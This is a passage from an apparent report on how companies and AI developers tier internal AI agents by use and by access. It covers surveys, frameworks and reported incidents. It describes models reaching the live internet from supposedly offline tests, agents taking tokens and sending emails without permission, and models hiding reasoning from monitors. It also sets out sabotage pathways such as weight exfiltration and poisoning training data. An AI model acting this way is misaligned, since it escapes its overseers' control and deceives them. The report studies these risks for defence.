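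More specific questions produced lower figures. When asked how often agents inherit access meant for a person or another system, 19% of respondents said often and 33% said sometimes. 23% said an agent's access usually depends on the permissions of the person making the request, and 18% said it depends on the agent's own permissions. Inheritance is clearly common, but Oso's claim that most companies let agents inherit human permissions by default goes further than these answers support.

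A third of respondents were unsure how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials, and another 9% said it rarely or never did. Yet 57% were at least moderately confident that their agents had clear identities and suitable access. Some of them may have been right, but a company that does not know how often it replaces credentials also does not know how long a stolen one would keep working, so it has little basis for estimating the damage.

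The survey for Zenity asked about behaviour as well as access. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations, and that only 8% of respondents said this never happened. Zenity's chief executive took the 8% figure to mean that violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". But a respondent who did not say "never" could have meant "rarely" or "I don't know", so 53% is the safer figure. "Exceeding permissions" could mean either that an agent got past a technical barrier or that it used access it had been given in a way nobody intended.

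The third survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), was conducted for Token Security and covers what happens after deployment. It reports that in the previous year most organisations had discovered at least one agent they hadn't known about. An organisation cannot assign a tier to an agent it does not know exists. The unknown agents most often turned up in internal automation and scripting, where an employee can easily build something useful without asking anyone.

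In the same survey, 53% of organisations let agents work by themselves on low-risk tasks while people reviewed riskier actions. This is sensible if the organisation judges the risk correctly. But if it judges an agent by its job and overlooks a powerful token, it removes the person who might have caught the agent using that token.

The surveys' incident rates vary considerably, even though the interviews took place within about five months of each other.

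| Survey's sponsor | When | Responses | Organisations reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 | 47% |
| Teleport | December 2025 | 205 | 35% confirmed, 24% suspected |
| Token Security | January 2026 | 418 | 65% |

Agents may have become more common over these months, but differences in questions and respondents could easily explain the variation too. None of the rates adjusts for the number of agents an organisation had, and an incident could be anything from a deleted test file to a leaked payroll. In the Token Security survey, 61% reported exposed data, 43% disrupted operations and 35% a financial loss. These figures suggest that the incidents were more serious than trivial errors, but they do not show how large the losses were.

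People have excess access too. In Palo Alto Networks' *Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey of more than 2,900 security decision-makers, 96% said human users in their organisations had far more access than their roles required. That is higher than the 74% who said agents often have too much, but the questions differ, so the figures don't establish that excess access is more common among people. The survey does show that the problem predates agents, and companies that have not solved it for their staff will probably find it hard to solve for agents.

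### Growing permissions without a history

None of these studies tracks a single agent's permissions from its approval onwards. Each survey covers one point in time, the telemetry covers one 90-day period, and Anthropic's comparison of new and experienced users is about supervision rather than permissions. The studies can show that agents have too much access, but not whether the agents started with it or gained it later.

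The closest evidence of growth comes from Claude Code's settings. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. For 5% of users the rule covered any command, and another 43% had rules broad enough to amount to the same thing. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. That growth must slow, because at that pace the share would pass 100% within a year.

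This is permission creep across a population of users. Each new rule removes a check without adding access, so the agent can reach the same things as before but there is less chance to stop it. The figures also don't show how many users later delete or narrow their rules, so they give some idea of g in the earlier accumulation model, the permissions people add, but not of r, the share they remove.

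The Token Security survey gives some indication of r, since only 21% of organisations had a formal process for retiring agents. The rest may still switch agents off informally, but old agents are easy to forget when nobody is responsible for removing them. The Cloud Security Alliance calls the permissions and credentials that forgotten agents keep "retirement debt".

By contrast, most developers who use public code repositories, which store software and its history, seem to write an AI coding agent's configuration and then leave it alone. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 6,145 of these configuration files and found that about 74% had been changed at most once since they were first saved. The share was 24% for files that control automated testing and release of software.

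Permissions in a file that nobody edits do not grow, but nobody trims them either, and the agent can still gain access through its user's account or a new key elsewhere. Many of the files may also have been too new to have much edit history. Only 31 of the files (0.5%) stated which permissions the agent should have, compared with a third of the testing and release files. The researchers treat the 0.5% as a rough indication, and many of the files contain written guidance rather than settings. If nobody has written down what an agent may do, a later reviewer has nothing to compare its current access with.

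The same repositories could supply the missing history. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that some configuration files record which actions an agent can take by itself, and suggests using them to compare closely supervised agents with more independent ones. Because a repository keeps every earlier version of a file, researchers could also trace how an agent's permissions changed over time. A company could do the same for its internal agents by saving each agent's permissions every month, although these records would omit any keys the agent could find for itself.

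## What AI developers and their critics say about agents used inside AI companies

Frontier developers give agents many of the same office tasks as other companies do, such as answering staff questions and tidying code. But their networks also hold the code that trains new models, the tests for whether a model is safe to use, and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). So these companies and their critics have had more reason than most to write down what an internal agent could do with its access.

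### The same task at a bank and at an AI company

A documentation assistant with a token that can edit the whole wiki would have the same entry in the register at a bank and at a frontier developer, but a bad edit could have different consequences. A bad edit to the bank's release instructions might cost $50,000, as in the earlier example. If the developer's wiki explains how to run the safety tests on a new model, a bad edit to that page could lead engineers to skip a test without knowing it and start using a model that should have failed.

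The damage at the developer would also be harder to correct than at a bank, which can restore last week's version of a broken app. A faulty safety test makes the developer less able to notice problems, and by the time it notices one, it may have already put the faulty model to work on developing the next. A single edit can therefore raise both of Christiano's quantities, the harm from one decision (ρ) and the delay before a correction (k).

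Researchers in the field of AI control ask whether a developer's safeguards would hold even if its own model were trying to get around them. They don't have to assume that current models have such aims, only that developers can't yet rule it out. They worry more about internal agents than about customers' agents, because an internal agent may have access to the model's weights, large amounts of computing power and the systems that monitor it.

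### Apollo Research on models behind closed doors

Stix and colleagues wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors* in April 2025 for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They use the narrow sense of internal deployment explained earlier. They acknowledge that almost nothing was public about what developers let their internal models do, so they spend much of the paper reasoning about incentives rather than documenting practice.

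One of their concerns is that a company's most capable model may be in use internally well before outsiders can test it. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Developers also have weaker incentives to add safeguards for their own staff than for customers, especially if the safeguards make the model less useful. Some internal versions comply with every request, including harmful ones, because researchers need them for experiments.

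An internal model might have permission to read the company's research code, write new code and run it. In the extreme case, it could change its own oversight or the training of its successor. In 2025, best practice was for an engineer to review AI-written code, but Stix and colleagues expected there to be more of it than people could check.

The paper's term "privileged access" refers to people's access to the model, not the model's access to company systems. The whole company might have it, or a few teams, or only the leadership. "Privileged application" is what those people use the model for, from light help with everyday work to taking over entire projects and working on them independently.

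The paper explains how the two worst cases mentioned earlier could happen. In the loss-of-control scenario, a developer automates its research with a scheming model, meaning one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model helps build a more capable successor, which takes over more of the research, and people understand less of that research with each generation. Meanwhile, the model could gather computing power or sabotage safety research without anyone noticing. In the other scenario, which doesn't require a scheming model, a small group inside the company uses an AI far more capable than any outside it to gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions.

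Full automation of research still seems some way off. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges the model to be well below the company's human researchers. METR (2026) tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Anthropic had a chance to edit METR's summary before METR approved it. But a model can damage a safety test without being able to do a researcher's whole job, so these assessments are more reassuring about runaway progress than about sabotage.

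Stix and colleagues recommend that developers test models for scheming before using them internally and set rules for which staff may use them and how. They also want developers to have a board and a dedicated team oversee internal use, share more information with selected staff and government agencies, and make joint emergency plans with governments. The proposed staff rules have tiers based on who may use a model, not on which systems the model may reach. A developer could therefore follow them exactly and still give a carefully vetted researcher's agent an access token with overly broad permissions.

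### Whether small internal tools are an exception

For their two scenarios, Stix and colleagues are surely right to exempt small, specialised tools. A small model that sorts support tickets can't covertly take over a company's research, whatever credentials it has.

The exemption is less convincing for accidents, which require much less capability. The PocketOS agent deleted the production database with one request. A simple clean-up tool with write access to the only copy of experimental results could destroy months of work. The loss would do negligible harm to society, but it would not be low-stakes for the company.

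The paper also makes an exception for models that monitor other models. A monitor can be small and only flag suspicious actions, but the developer relies on its output to control larger models. If the monitor fails, every agent it watches has one safeguard fewer. This argument is based on effective access, and it also applies to other small tools, such as a program that summarises safety test results or decides which alerts a person sees first.

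Judging an agent's stakes by its access alone would also be a mistake. A spelling corrector and a frontier model might both have permission to edit the training code, but only the frontier model could plausibly plant a weakness there and hide it.

### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

Anthropic's risk reports define the threat by a model's access rather than its job. The April 2026 update, on Claude Mythos Preview, describes the threat as a model "with access to powerful affordances within an organization", meaning powerful ways to act. The model could use these to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

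In its February 2026 report, Anthropic considered eight pathways to such harm. Two involve sabotage inside other AI developers and major governments. The other six could occur through Anthropic's own systems and require very different kinds of access.

| Pathway | What the model would need to reach |
|---|---|
| Doing safety research slightly badly on many tasks | Ordinary research work |
| Sabotaging a particular piece of safety research | Experiments and their results |
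| Hiding weaknesses in code to help later models | The company's code |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | The training data |
| Copying its weights out and operating independently | Its weights and a way off the network |
| Running inside the company without oversight | Computing power and a way around the monitoring |

Narrower permissions would help least with the first pathway, because a model assigned to safety research needs no extra access to do it badly.

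Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe through internal use, the report considers Anthropic's safeguards likely to prevent it, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the model had unknown, pervasive misalignment.

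The report assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. The distinction matters because some of Anthropic's monitoring reviews an agent's actions afterwards, when people can still repair reversible damage. For irreversible damage, the company has to rely on safeguards that act beforehand, such as code reviews, isolated environments and filters that block an action.

Anthropic also considers catastrophic harm from customers' use "unlikely compared with internal usage", at least for the kinds of misalignment it knows about or that appear only in certain situations. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had often deployed agents internally first because mistakes there do less harm. Both views can be right, because internal use keeps embarrassing errors among colleagues at a company that buys a model, but puts agents closest to the most dangerous assets at a company that builds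 models.

Anthropic has become less confident over time. Its pilot report of October 2025 put the risk of sabotage at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company rated the broader category of misalignment risk as low. In the September system card, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also had a stronger internal model that it did not plan to release, and that it was not slowing development broadly.

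### Tests that were not offline

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents that occurred while Anthropic was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was online, and the models got into real systems belonging to other organisations.

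Anthropic found three of the incidents by July in a search of about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, so Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

The models were doing a hacking exercise, so the incidents are stronger evidence of a mistake about access than of disobedience. Describing the job as "practises attacks in a simulated network" would have seemed accurate but hidden the possibility of harm to a real company. The delay also matters, because nobody could correct the January incident for about seven months.

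These figures don't give a useful rate of misbehaviour. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because the wider search covered far more ordinary work. To estimate how often a model with unexpected internet access misuses it, Anthropic would need to count only the transcripts in which the model had that access.

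The August report also disclosed a gap in supervision, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Risk Report* as "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". Safeguards can't stop agents they don't cover, so the claim that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe depends on Anthropic knowing where all its agents are.

These reports also include cases of ordinary overeagerness. NDTV, quoting Anthropic's February report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, says the model sent emails without permission. In internal pilot use, it also acquired authentication tokens, much like the agents in the Claude Code log described earlier.

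Outside reviewers with limited access have checked parts of Anthropic's argument. METR and an internal team each reviewed the October 2025 pilot, and both accepted the overall risk level but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had judged Opus 4.6's research ability mainly from a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of most of its tests. That is thin evidence, especially since the respondents all worked for the company.

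In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review of the August report as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers say they kept all their conclusions. But reviewers who see only a report can judge whether its argument is coherent; they cannot check whether the company's agents have only the access it describes.

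### The search exercise that stopped OpenAI's training

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model doing a training exercise in web search gained limited access to the live internet and reached a public chatbot. It was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web. Few reviewers would class a search exercise as high-stakes. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026) quotes the company as explaining that its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use) "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

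After its monitors detected the access, OpenAI stopped the exercise and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The incident did much less harm than the PocketOS one but drew a much stronger response. That makes sense if OpenAI was responding to what the model might have done with the internet rather than to what it did.

OpenAI had already tightened its controls that summer, after unreleased models were involved in a July hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. The company had interrupted some training for two weeks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also reduced standing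 privileges, which are permissions that stay switched on, and changed its networks so that a break-in to one workload would not automatically open others. These are sensible ways to keep one kind of access from leading to another, but the September incident happened after OpenAI announced them.

Eight days into the affair, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", so the company does not expect to reach that standard soon.

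In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out controls for research, staff use and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Research models train without live internet access. Once a model passes the review for staff use, employees can use it with the internet and company systems. The review comes just before the model's access grows, so the arrangement is closer to tiering by access than by job.

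OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, required safeguards before OpenAI deployed a model with "High" capability, but required them during development only if the model reached the higher "Critical" level.

OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take three or four more actions before it stopped. The 35 seconds begin only when someone or something gives the instruction, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. The system is therefore much better at ending a long series of bad actions than at preventing a single one.

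Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. OpenAI announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of obstructing investigations and endangering public and private computer systems. EconoTimes reports at least 80 alleged escapes from testing environments. According to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the suit also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims. These are allegations, but like OpenAI's own reports, they concern whether its agents could reach more than the company believed.

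### Keeping the strongest models inside

Some people in the industry want to reserve the most capable models for internal use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes this debate at both companies. Many employees no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely, and the sources say those models are hard or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

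The sources also said some models hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, monitoring that relies on a model's written reasoning will catch less than developers expect. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety arguments both depend on monitoring. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter, so the article is weak evidence of how common these views are. The article is consistent with what both companies have disclosed about their tests.

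Keeping a model internal would make it harder for outside criminals to misuse, but the model would still work close to the weights, the training code and the safety tests. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company added that it may slow down or hold back even at a cost to itself. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

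### What the law asks about internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must review those assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, and send summaries to the state every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. A catastrophe means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so an accident like the one at PocketOS falls far below that threshold.

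Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show they comply with parts of the EU AI Act. Signatories commit to assessing and reducing severe risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The main safety report is due when a company puts the model on the European market, so the code is less suited to models that never leave the company. The Act's preamble exempts some purely internal uses of a company's own models, but says that models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the Act's obligations.

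The code also addresses drift. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its safety report on a model if new integrations increase the risk, and must consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. Connecting an old model to a new system could therefore require a new assessment even if the model has not changed.

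These rules apply to a model mainly based on how much computing power went into it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's compliance document, depends on legal thresholds for computing power, but its Preparedness Framework does not. A small monitoring model could fall below the thresholds even if the company relies on it heavily. The rest of the EU AI Act sorts systems mostly by use.

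### How much of this applies to an ordinary company

A bank that rents a model from a vendor has no model weights for its agent to copy and isn't developing a new model for it to sabotage, so the worst of the developers' scenarios don't apply to it. The duties in SB 53 and the code don't apply either, because they fall on developers. The developers' incidents are also a poor guide to how often a documentation assistant will misbehave, because they involved tests of unusually capable models, sometimes without the safeguards that customers get.

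Some of Anthropic's pathways have counterparts at a bank, and these could occur without a scheming model. An agent that maintains the bank's fraud checks could weaken them by mistake, and a false entry in the wiki could mislead every agent that reads it. An agent could also keep running on a forgotten account after its project ends.

The errors about access are the part of the evidence that applies best outside AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI employ specialists in containing models and had strong reasons to contain them properly, yet both ran exercises in which a supposedly offline model could reach the internet. A bank has less expertise and usually less reason to check, so it should test what an agent can reach before assigning it a tier, instead of relying on the team's description.

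A bank may also have fewer ways than an AI developer to discover its mistakes. OpenAI monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, and this kind of monitoring produced the coding-agent alerts described earlier. In August, Anthropic could find an incident from January because it had kept the transcripts. A company that deletes its agents' logs after 30 days would no longer have had the records.

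## How agents are assigned to tiers, by use and by access

After a company tests what its agents can reach, it still needs a rule for turning the results into tiers. Those results would matter little under the EU's AI Act and the US government's rules for its own agencies, which sort AI mainly by what people use it for. Some newer schemes, written for agents, also score access.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

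The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and places heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A system's class depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The provider is usually the company that developed the system, so a company that builds an agent for its own staff can be the provider. The provider sets out the intended purpose in documents such as the instructions for use and the technical documentation.

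Under the Act, a system can be high-risk if it is a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as certain medical devices, or a safety component in one. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. According to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the annex specifies purposes in each of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. In critical infrastructure, a system is high-risk only if it serves as a safety component, according to the Austrian regulator RTR.

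A provider can also claim an exemption for a listed use that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four grounds for this:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them, unless a person properly reviews the result.
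- It prepares material for an assessment.

The law firm Freshfields cites converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and a provider that relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) adds that providers should read the four grounds narrowly and can't avoid the high-risk class just by requiring human involvement.

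An internal coding agent would not normally be high-risk under these rules, because writing software for the company is not a listed use. This is true whether the agent can edit one test file or delete the production database. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* reduces the process to six questions, none of which concerns credentials or permissions.

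The documentation assistant would probably stay out of the high-risk class even at a company that runs critical digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists examples that fall outside the class, including AI for managing trouble tickets and AI that helps staff use a technical guide to network maintenance. Access is a factor in a few of the other examples. The Commission describes one, a program that watches a power grid's networks for cyberattacks, as independent of the systems that control the grid. Another is a patrol robot that can detect problems but cannot intervene. These limits on access would reassure a security engineer if someone had verified them.

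How a provider describes a system can also change its class. In May, the European Commission published its non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to help companies apply the test. In *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected a final version by the end of the year. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the system's purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not prevent this if the sales material promoted those uses.

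This is a sensible defence against vendors who make sweeping promises but accept no responsibility. But it also means a company could move a general assistant out of the high-risk class by describing its job more narrowly in every document, without removing any of its permissions.

### When the purpose changes

The Act has a rule for drift in use. If the human-resources department starts asking the documentation assistant to rank employees for promotion, the assistant would probably become high-risk, because employment is one of the listed areas. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose in this way can take on the provider's duties, even if it bought the system from someone else.

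No equivalent rule covers drift in permissions. If an engineer gives the assistant write access to the production database, its purpose does not change, so its class stays the same.

According to Freshfields, the draft guidelines also generally require companies to assess agents that work together as one system, except for separable parts that do strictly procedural or preparatory work and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. If a hiring agent relied on the documentation assistant to interpret the company's promotion rules, the assistant could therefore become part of a high-risk system. This rule takes account of who acts on an agent's output, which is part of the agent's effective access, but only when the final use is on the list of high-risk uses.

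The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. For most systems already in service on those dates, the duties apply only if the design later changes significantly. It is far from clear that a new access token would count as a design change.

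The same regulation narrows the meaning of "safety component". A system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI meant only for automation or for helping users does not qualify, so an internal coding agent is even less likely to be high-risk.

### High-impact AI in US agencies

The US Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memo M-25-21 sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. It treats a use as "high-impact", with or without human oversight, if the output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect certain interests. These include people's rights, their access to services such as housing and credit, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and sensitive government information. The memo also lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including traffic control and hiring.

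High-impact AI needs testing before use, an impact assessment, an independent review and continuing monitoring. Without a waiver, an agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet these requirements.

An agency's internal coding agent would usually fall outside this definition, since officials rarely base a decision about someone's rights on the code it writes. It could qualify if it worked on traffic-signal software, for example, because one of the 15 categories covers designing or testing systems that would endanger people if they failed.

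A reviewer could also argue from the agent's access, since the definition covers actions as well as decisions, and deleting a database of classified records would significantly affect sensitive information. But the list of presumed categories refers to "the use or expected use" of AI, and nobody expects a coding agent to delete classified records. Probably only a reviewer already worried about the agent's permissions would accept the argument.

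OMB handles later changes better than the EU does. Its definition of a "significant modification" includes any change in an AI system's functions, context or scope that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Giving an agent access to a production database could easily do that. However, agencies must plan for such changes in the impact assessment, which is required only for high-impact AI. A coding agent that starts outside that category could gain one permission after another without triggering a reassessment. The agency's chief AI officer can revisit the agent's classification at any time, but someone first has to give the officer a reason to.

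### The ARC framework

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) proposed a way for organisations to tier the agents they build for themselves in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. An assessor scores the agent 1, 2 or 3 on twelve dimensions. Three cover its power to decide: its autonomy, the scope of its decisions and its control over other agents. Four cover what it can do and access: the actions it may take, the systems it can reach, the sensitivity of its data and the routes by which data can leave. The other five cover how harm could spread or last: blast radius, reversibility, memory, how closely its actions follow on from one another, and whether it combines information over time.

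For example, an agent scores 1 for action authority if it can only read or advise, 2 if it can create or change content, and 3 if it can carry out whole transactions.

The highest score largely determines the tier. An agent with a 3 on any dimension goes into Tier 3, the top tier. An agent whose highest score is 2 goes into Tier 2, and only an agent with all 1s can be in Tier 1. The assessor also rates how independently the agent works on a separate five-level scale, and the highest level puts the agent in Tier 3 regardless of its other scores. A Tier 1 agent needs basic measures such as documentation and logs. A Tier 2 agent also needs measures such as a kill switch, while a Tier 3 agent may need an outside review and board approval.

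ARC includes an example profile for a "knowledge assistant", which fits the documentation assistant well. The profile scores 2 for memory, because the assistant remembers the current session, and 2 for data sensitivity, because it reads internal documents. The other ten scores are 1. If the company let the documentation assistant edit pages, connected it to a second internal system and gave it permanent memory, each change would raise one score by a point.

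| Dimension | As approved | With write access | With a second system | With permanent memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action authority | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| System reach | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Memory | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other eight dimensions, added together | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Average | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| Tier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

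The average stays below 1.5, the level ARC associates with medium risk, but the assistant still moves to Tier 3 because one of its scores is now 3. Liu and colleagues designed the rule this way because they believe no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. The rule suits a definition of stakes based on the worst plausible harm, because an average, which is better suited to measuring typical harm, could hide one disastrous permission among eleven harmless scores.

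The example also shows that a less dangerous change can put an agent in a higher tier. The assistant stays in Tier 2 when it gains permission to edit pages, which could let it corrupt the release instructions. It moves to Tier 3 when it gains permanent memory, even if it remembers only which colleagues prefer short answers. A careful assessor would raise the score for blast radius to 3 as soon as the assistant could edit those instructions, because a bad release could affect every customer, but a hurried assessor might change only the score for action authority.

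### Problems with ARC's scores

Liu and colleagues applied ARC to typical examples of seven kinds of agent. Four were placed in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1, the lowest. Only one of the 531,441 possible combinations of scores leads to Tier 1. An agent that reads any internal document, or remembers what its user wrote a minute ago, already has a score of 2, which rules out Tier 1. ARC is therefore close to a two-tier system for agents inside a company.

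The top tier may also fill up quickly. Suppose that an agent had a 5% chance of scoring 3 on each dimension, independently of the others. Its chance of at least one 3 would be

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

Real scores tend to rise together, so the share would probably be lower, but a large part of a company's agents could still need an outside review. The company would then have to spend heavily or make the reviews superficial. Liu and colleagues accept that some people will find ARC too restrictive. They reply that identifying serious risks early will help useful products last. That may be true, but the company would still have to pay for the reviews.

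An agent's tier depends heavily on who scores it, as the researchers' own scores show. They expect a tool that only suggests code to be in Tier 1, but their worked example puts it in Tier 2. They describe transaction agents as able to execute purchases and payments, yet give them 1 for action authority, the score for an agent that can only read or advise. Under a literal reading of the rubric, an agent with full authority over payments would score 3 for action authority and move from Tier 2 to Tier 3. The researchers acknowledge that people may score the same agent differently.

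The average never decides an agent's tier, because an agent cannot average 1.5 without scoring at least 2 on something, and that score already puts it in Tier 2 or higher. The average may still help a company choose which of its Tier 3 agents to review first.

ARC can also miss dangerous combinations of permissions. An agent that can edit code scores 2 for action authority. An agent that can also edit the tests its code must pass gets the same score, even though it can rewrite the checks on its own work, as the bank's currency trader could.

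The tier also barely reflects partial improvements. In the example of a highly autonomous agent, four dimensions score 3. If the company fixed three of them, the agent would be much safer but would still be in Tier 3, so a company that cares only about the label has no reason to start fixing them.

A more basic problem is that ARC relies on what the assessor believes about the agent's access. PocketOS thought its token was for managing domains, and its agent was working in a staging environment, so an honest assessor could have given it low scores for reach and blast radius, added them correctly, and still assigned the wrong tier. Liu and colleagues also describe ARC as a static snapshot that may not capture drift. They recommend reassessing an agent when its tools, capabilities or setting change, but the assessor has to learn about the change first.

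Only illustrative examples support ARC so far. Researchers could test it properly by scoring several hundred agents and checking whether those in Tier 3 caused more serious incidents than those in Tier 2.

### The same agents under different schemes

Some schemes written for agents give access less weight. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses four tiers based on the likely consequences of failure, and illustrates them with kinds of work. Information retrieval is in the low tier because people can easily check the result, while deploying code is in the high tier and healthcare in the critical tier. A reviewer who went by these examples would leave the documentation assistant in the low tier even if it could read a key to the production database.

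The table compares the results for three agents. The EU and OMB entries apply to an ordinary company or agency with no unusual safety work.

| Scheme | Documentation assistant | The same assistant with a production key in reach | Coding agent that can change production |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| OMB memo | Not high-impact | Probably not high-impact | Usually not high-impact |
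| Syed and colleagues | Low | Low | High |
| ARC | Tier 2 | Tier 3, if the assessor knows about the key | Tier 3 |

Only ARC puts the assistant in a different tier because of the key, and then only if somebody has found it.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI considers access and reversibility alongside the use case, so it should also prompt a reviewer to ask about the key. The guidance on agentic AI services from six cyber agencies classifies an agent's actions rather than the whole agent. A company could then let the documentation assistant answer questions freely but require approval before it edits the release instructions. This is more precise than a single tier and wastes less of reviewers' time. It works less well for an agent that can run any command, because nobody can list all of its possible actions in advance.

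### In defence of tiers based on use

The AI Act aims to protect people who often have no say in whether a company uses AI on them. The European Commission describes the high-risk class as limited to systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act was not designed to find stray database keys, so it would be unfair to criticise it for missing them.

An agent that reads job applications and recommends which to reject may need only to read one folder and write a list. A reviewer who looked only at its permissions would put it in the low tier, although it could unfairly deny thousands of people a job. Because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were turned down, the harm could also continue for years, which would be a very long delay k in Christiano's terms.

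ARC accounts for an agent's use less well than the laws do. Its checklist of extra risk factors includes decisions about credit, but Liu and colleagues use the checklist only to recommend controls, not to assign tiers. An agent that helps a bank refuse loans could therefore get a lower tier than a harmless research assistant with permanent memory.

The law also has a good reason to leave some access risks to companies. When an agent deletes a company's own database, the company bears much of the loss, so it has a strong incentive to prevent a repeat. An employer that wrongly rejects an applicant, by contrast, may lose nothing. Legal duties for every coding agent with a production key would create a lot of paperwork, much of it to protect companies from their own mistakes. This argument is weaker when customers suffer too, as they did when PocketOS lost its bookings.

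Finally, organisations already have staff who control access. OMB notes in its memo that the AI risk review "is separate from, and does not supersede," agencies' process for authorising their information systems. An AI office can therefore concentrate on the effects of decisions while a security team manages access.

### Two correct reviews and one missed risk

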